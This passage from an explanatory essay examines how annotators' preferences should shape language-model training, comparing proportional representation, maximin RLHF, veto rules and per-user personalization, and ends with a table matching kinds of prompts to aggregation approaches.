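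Only the authority model makes annotators' judgments binding. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature" and sets two conditions for their authority. They must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer probably also has to consent. Existing annotator pools mostly fail the first condition, and Coyne notes that developers seldom consent explicitly.

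Coyne's own sorting of prompts poses a problem for the case for proportionality. Whether a model should sound excited or neutral is a question of style, which Coyne leaves mainly to the developer because the company owns the product and other people lack standing. The standard example of an unfairly treated minority concerns emojis, which are also a question of style, so on this view annotators have no authority over them.

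Defenders of proportionality can reply that the claim to influence a model belongs to the people who have to use it. A newspaper can choose its own style because readers can buy a different newspaper. This justification for choosing freely weakens as people have fewer alternatives, for instance if their school or employer requires them to use a particular model.

The reply makes it important to decide who belongs to the population. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, distinguish annotators and users from people who are affected without using the model, such as patients whose doctor uses it to write clinical notes. If annotators' authority comes from representing the people the results affect, a panel on clinical notes should include patients.

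Coyne's clearest case for giving a panel authority is political controversy, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The panel could decide whether the model answers, but not what the facts are.

Being representative may not give a panel authority, either. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin criticized the idea that a parliament should resemble the nation as a map resembles a country. A map gives information about a country but doesn't act for it. Likewise, an assembly that merely resembles the public hasn't been authorized by the public and doesn't have to answer to it. The political scientist Henry Farrell applies this criticism to AI companies in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. OpenAI once asked for experiments in which a representative group would discuss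 how models should behave, but said the results would not be binding, at least at first. Farrell points out that such a group will probably have dissolved before the public can object to its conclusions.

Proportional guarantees partly answer this criticism, because they restrict the outcome as well as the membership of the panel. If a company promised to publish the ballots and accept the result, outsiders could check whether a committee satisfied EJR+ and object if it didn't. The company would still choose the questions, the pool of responses and the number of seats, and the public couldn't vote it out. Coyne also warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to annotators while keeping most of the control. A developer would be doing this if it called its annotators representatives but removed those it disagreed with.

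### Equal people, unequal stakes

The best argument for letting size matter is that people should count equally, so forty people with equally strong claims should together have forty times the claim of one. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* relies on a weaker principle, that the training objective should not systematically disadvantage any group. Giving every group the same share of influence could also satisfy that principle.

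A maximin rule does something close to this by making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose each group's benefit is the probability of getting the answer it prefers. In the 60/40 split over emojis, maximin gives each kind of answer a probability of 50%. It does the same when the split is 99 to 1, so each member of the smaller group has 99 times as much influence as each member of the larger one.

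*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to preference training. The method sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then refitting the models. It then trains the policy by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest reward under the current policy and updating the policy to raise that reward.

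The researchers tested the method on two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained on that model beat the original model 55% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. The maximin policy beat the original model 57.5% of the time by the larger group's standards and 60% by the smaller group's. Some of this advantage came from the data, since using a single reward model trained on equal amounts of data from each group gave win rates of 56% and 52%.

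In another of their experiments, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can be both, so maximin could please everyone. It can't do that when one group wants emojis and the other wants none.

The successor paper *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines whether maximin still protects the worst-off group when the data contain few of its members. The original method's paper describes an even split of users for training the group reward models, so its main comparison doesn't answer this question. Maximin also has a problem with comparison data, because Bradley–Terry scores matter only through their differences. Adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group appears to be worst off.

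Maximin does better than proportionality when a small group has much more at stake. Suppose 3% of users have an eating disorder, and a model can either include or omit a calorie target when it answers questions about weight loss. Including the target lowers each of these users' wellbeing by 50 points, while omitting it lowers everyone else's by one point. A proportional policy would include the target in 97% of answers. Under JR with five seats, the 3% would have no claim. Maximin would include the target in only about 2% of answers, because the two groups' expected losses are equal when the probability of including it is 1/51. Never including it would give the lowest average loss.

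Preference comparisons don't reveal these losses, but the affected users can describe them. Coyne notes that people in the right position can often anticipate harms that others miss, so when annotators provide evidence about harm, it matters more to include a wide range of them than to match each group's share of the population. A few credible reports can justify leaving out the calorie target, even if the people who made them are far too few to meet any quota.

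Groups with cruel views create the opposite problem. Suppose 5% of annotators want answers that mock disabled people. Proportional probabilities would produce such answers 5% of the time, and JR would require one on a slate of twenty if all of these annotators approved the same one. Maximin would be worse, because with only two kinds of answer and equal stakes, it would produce mocking ones half the time.

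Defenders of proportionality can reply that people have a claim to influence the answers they receive, but not to have a model abuse others. Developers can enforce this limit by removing abusive responses before anyone votes. The voting guarantees still apply to the remaining responses, and people with cruel views keep their full influence over other questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe maximizing total benefit and limiting harm as two optimization problems over the same set of possible impacts on people. Developers can therefore ban the worst impacts first, then use a proportional rule to choose among the rest.

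Prior limits give power to whoever sets them, and a developer could use them to remove a view simply because it is unpopular. To prevent this, the developer should base each limit on a public reason, such as harm to people outside the group, and set it before counting any votes.

### The right to block

A group too small to win a seat might still block something it finds intolerable. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) contrasts a buffet with ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. Guests at a buffet can ignore the dishes they dislike, but everyone in the department has to follow all ten guidelines, so keeping out rules that a group strongly opposes may matter more than including its favourites. A set of instructions that a model must always follow is more like the guidelines than the buffet.

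Their axiom, the proportional multiwinner veto core, gives groups blocking power in proportion to their size, and some committee always satisfies it. In the simplest case, n voters choose k of m options. If more than

ℓ · n/(m − k + 1)

voters all put the same ℓ options at the bottom of their rankings, in any order, none of those options can be on the committee. With 100 annotators, five seats and ten options, 17 people can block one option. With fifty options, it takes only three people.

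Three people could therefore keep out a guideline that would harm them, although they would need at least 17 to claim one of the five seats. This protection is fragile, because if ten of the fifty options are versions of the harmful guideline, it takes 22 people to block them all. A single person with a serious objection can't block anything in either case, so proportional vetoes can't replace limits that protect everyone.

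One group's right to block an option can also conflict with another group's right to a seat. In the case with ten options, suppose twenty annotators rank one option first and the other eighty rank it last. Proportionality for solid coalitions requires the committee to include this option, while the veto core requires the committee to exclude it. If the committee is a slate of answers, including the option is reasonable because the eighty can ignore it. If the options are rules that the model applies to everyone, the veto is easier to justify.

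### What a proportional share costs

Even if a group does have a claim that matches its size, giving it a share of the outcomes can lower total satisfaction. In the running example, five a's receive 300 approvals, while three a's and two b's receive 260. *The Price of Justified Representation* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) proves that requiring JR on a committee of k can reduce the highest possible number of approvals by a factor of about √k/2, but not by much more for large committees. *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) shows that the loss also grows no faster than about √k for committees that satisfy EJR+ and that supporters could pay for from equal budgets. EJR alone doesn't ensure this limit.

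The cases where JR reduces total approvals by a factor of √k/2 are often those where proportionality is most needed. Suppose 1,000 people choose options to fill a committee's 100 seats. One hundred of them approve the same 100 options, and the other 900 form ninety groups of ten, each approving a single option of its own. Choosing the most popular options gives 10,000 approvals, all from the same 100 people. JR requires an option for each of the ninety groups, which leaves ten seats for the popular options and gives 1,900 approvals in total. The number of approvals falls by a factor of more than five, but the number of people who approve at least one chosen option rises from 100 to 1,000.

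Elkind and colleagues also show that JR never requires a committee to serve fewer people in this sense, and that EJR reduces the highest possible number by at most a quarter. In elections they generated from three standard statistical models, committees satisfying JR came close to the best available combinations of approvals and people served. The loss in approvals or people served is therefore a weak general objection, though it can matter in a particular case, as it did in the Moral Machine experiment.

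Inconsistent behaviour is a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of people want a model to refuse to write insults about private individuals and 40% want it to comply. If the model refuses 60% of the time at random, a user who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one insult, so the majority loses almost completely. A proportional set of written rules could also be inconsistent, and a model can't follow both a rule to comply and a rule to refuse. Aziz and colleagues suggest that when people are strongly polarized, giving each side its share of a joint statement may force the statement to include contradictory points.

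Questions like these need a single answer, so a compromise or a majority decision is usually better than giving each group a share of the answers. A compromise, such as allowing satire of public figures but refusing to insult private individuals, is preferable if most people find it nearly as good as their favourite option. Otherwise, a majority vote is easier to defend if the losing side has a real chance of winning on other rules. If the same minority loses on every rule, it could instead decide some rules on its own. This gives it a share of influence across questions while keeping each answer predictable.

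### Giving each user a different model

When an answer affects only the person who receives it, a model that knows each user's preference can satisfy everyone.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, and training takes only one comparison from each sampled person. The paper compares the policy with the best fixed mix of answers for each group. With enough data, the average benefit of this mix exceeds the policy's by at most a factor of

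(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where β is higher when people more reliably choose the response that benefits them more. The factor is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 2.5 at β = 5. The guarantee gets weaker as choices become more reliable, because someone who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is.

This guarantee applies to every group at once, so it is stronger than maximin, which depends only on the worst-off group and may leave other groups worse off than necessary. A group's size affects how much data the developer must collect, but not the standard the policy must meet. For the same statistical error, a group that makes up 1% of the population requires a total sample ten times as large as a group that makes up 10%.

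The researchers tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed mix was on average 1.08 times as good as the method's policy, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning from human feedback. The worst-served group therefore got about 93% of the benefit of its best fixed mix under the method and 78% under Nash learning.

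The developer has to name the groups in advance, and the system must be able to tell who belongs to them, for example from account settings. A group the developer doesn't name gets no guarantee of its own. The small gains in *PRISM-X* suggest that personalisation may also achieve less in conversation than with coffee. Ziems and colleagues say that personalisation gives users some control, but that it is still unclear whether models will make users too dependent or reinforce their biases.

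A personal model also doesn't settle conflicts with people outside the conversation. A model that writes insults about a neighbour would satisfy the user who wants them, but not the neighbour. Patients similarly have an interest in how their doctor's model summarizes their records, even if the doctor is happy with it.

### Where the argument holds

Whether the four premises hold depends on the prompt.

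| Kind of prompt | Example | Main weakness in the case for proportional shares | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | a safe dose | some annotators are wrong | check the evidence |
| Personal style | emojis | each user can have a different answer | let the user choose |
| Serious harm | calorie targets for people with eating disorders | a small group may have the most at stake | set limits in advance |
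| Community standard | whether quoting offensive song lyrics is acceptable | annotators may only be providing evidence | measure the range of views, then decide |
| Common rule | when to refuse a request | users need consistent behaviour | seek a compromise, or vote with rights to block |
| Contested public question | how to reduce income inequality | annotators may lack authority | give views proportional space |

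The case for letting a group's size determine its influence is strongest on contested public questions. Many people learn about these questions from the same model, and reasonable people still disagree once factual errors are corrected. Personal models would be a poor solution because each user might hear only their own side. A single reply that gives each position space in proportion to its support avoids this.

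Even here, size should determine only part of the answer. A small group's factual evidence or report of serious harm deserves space regardless of how many people share its conclusion. The argument also depends on a representative panel and a developer that has agreed to follow the panel's judgments. Without that agreement, a proportional summary can still be an accurate and useful description of public opinion, but it gives the public no power over the model.

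Many prompts belong to several rows of the table. A question about abortion law can involve facts, values and a user in distress. Someone has to decide which parts are open to a vote, and Coyne suggests asking whether that decision, too, should extend the developer's judgment, follow evidence or rest on the public's authority. If the developer decides alone, it can classify a disagreement as a factual error or a matter of style, and so remove a group's claim before any votes are counted.
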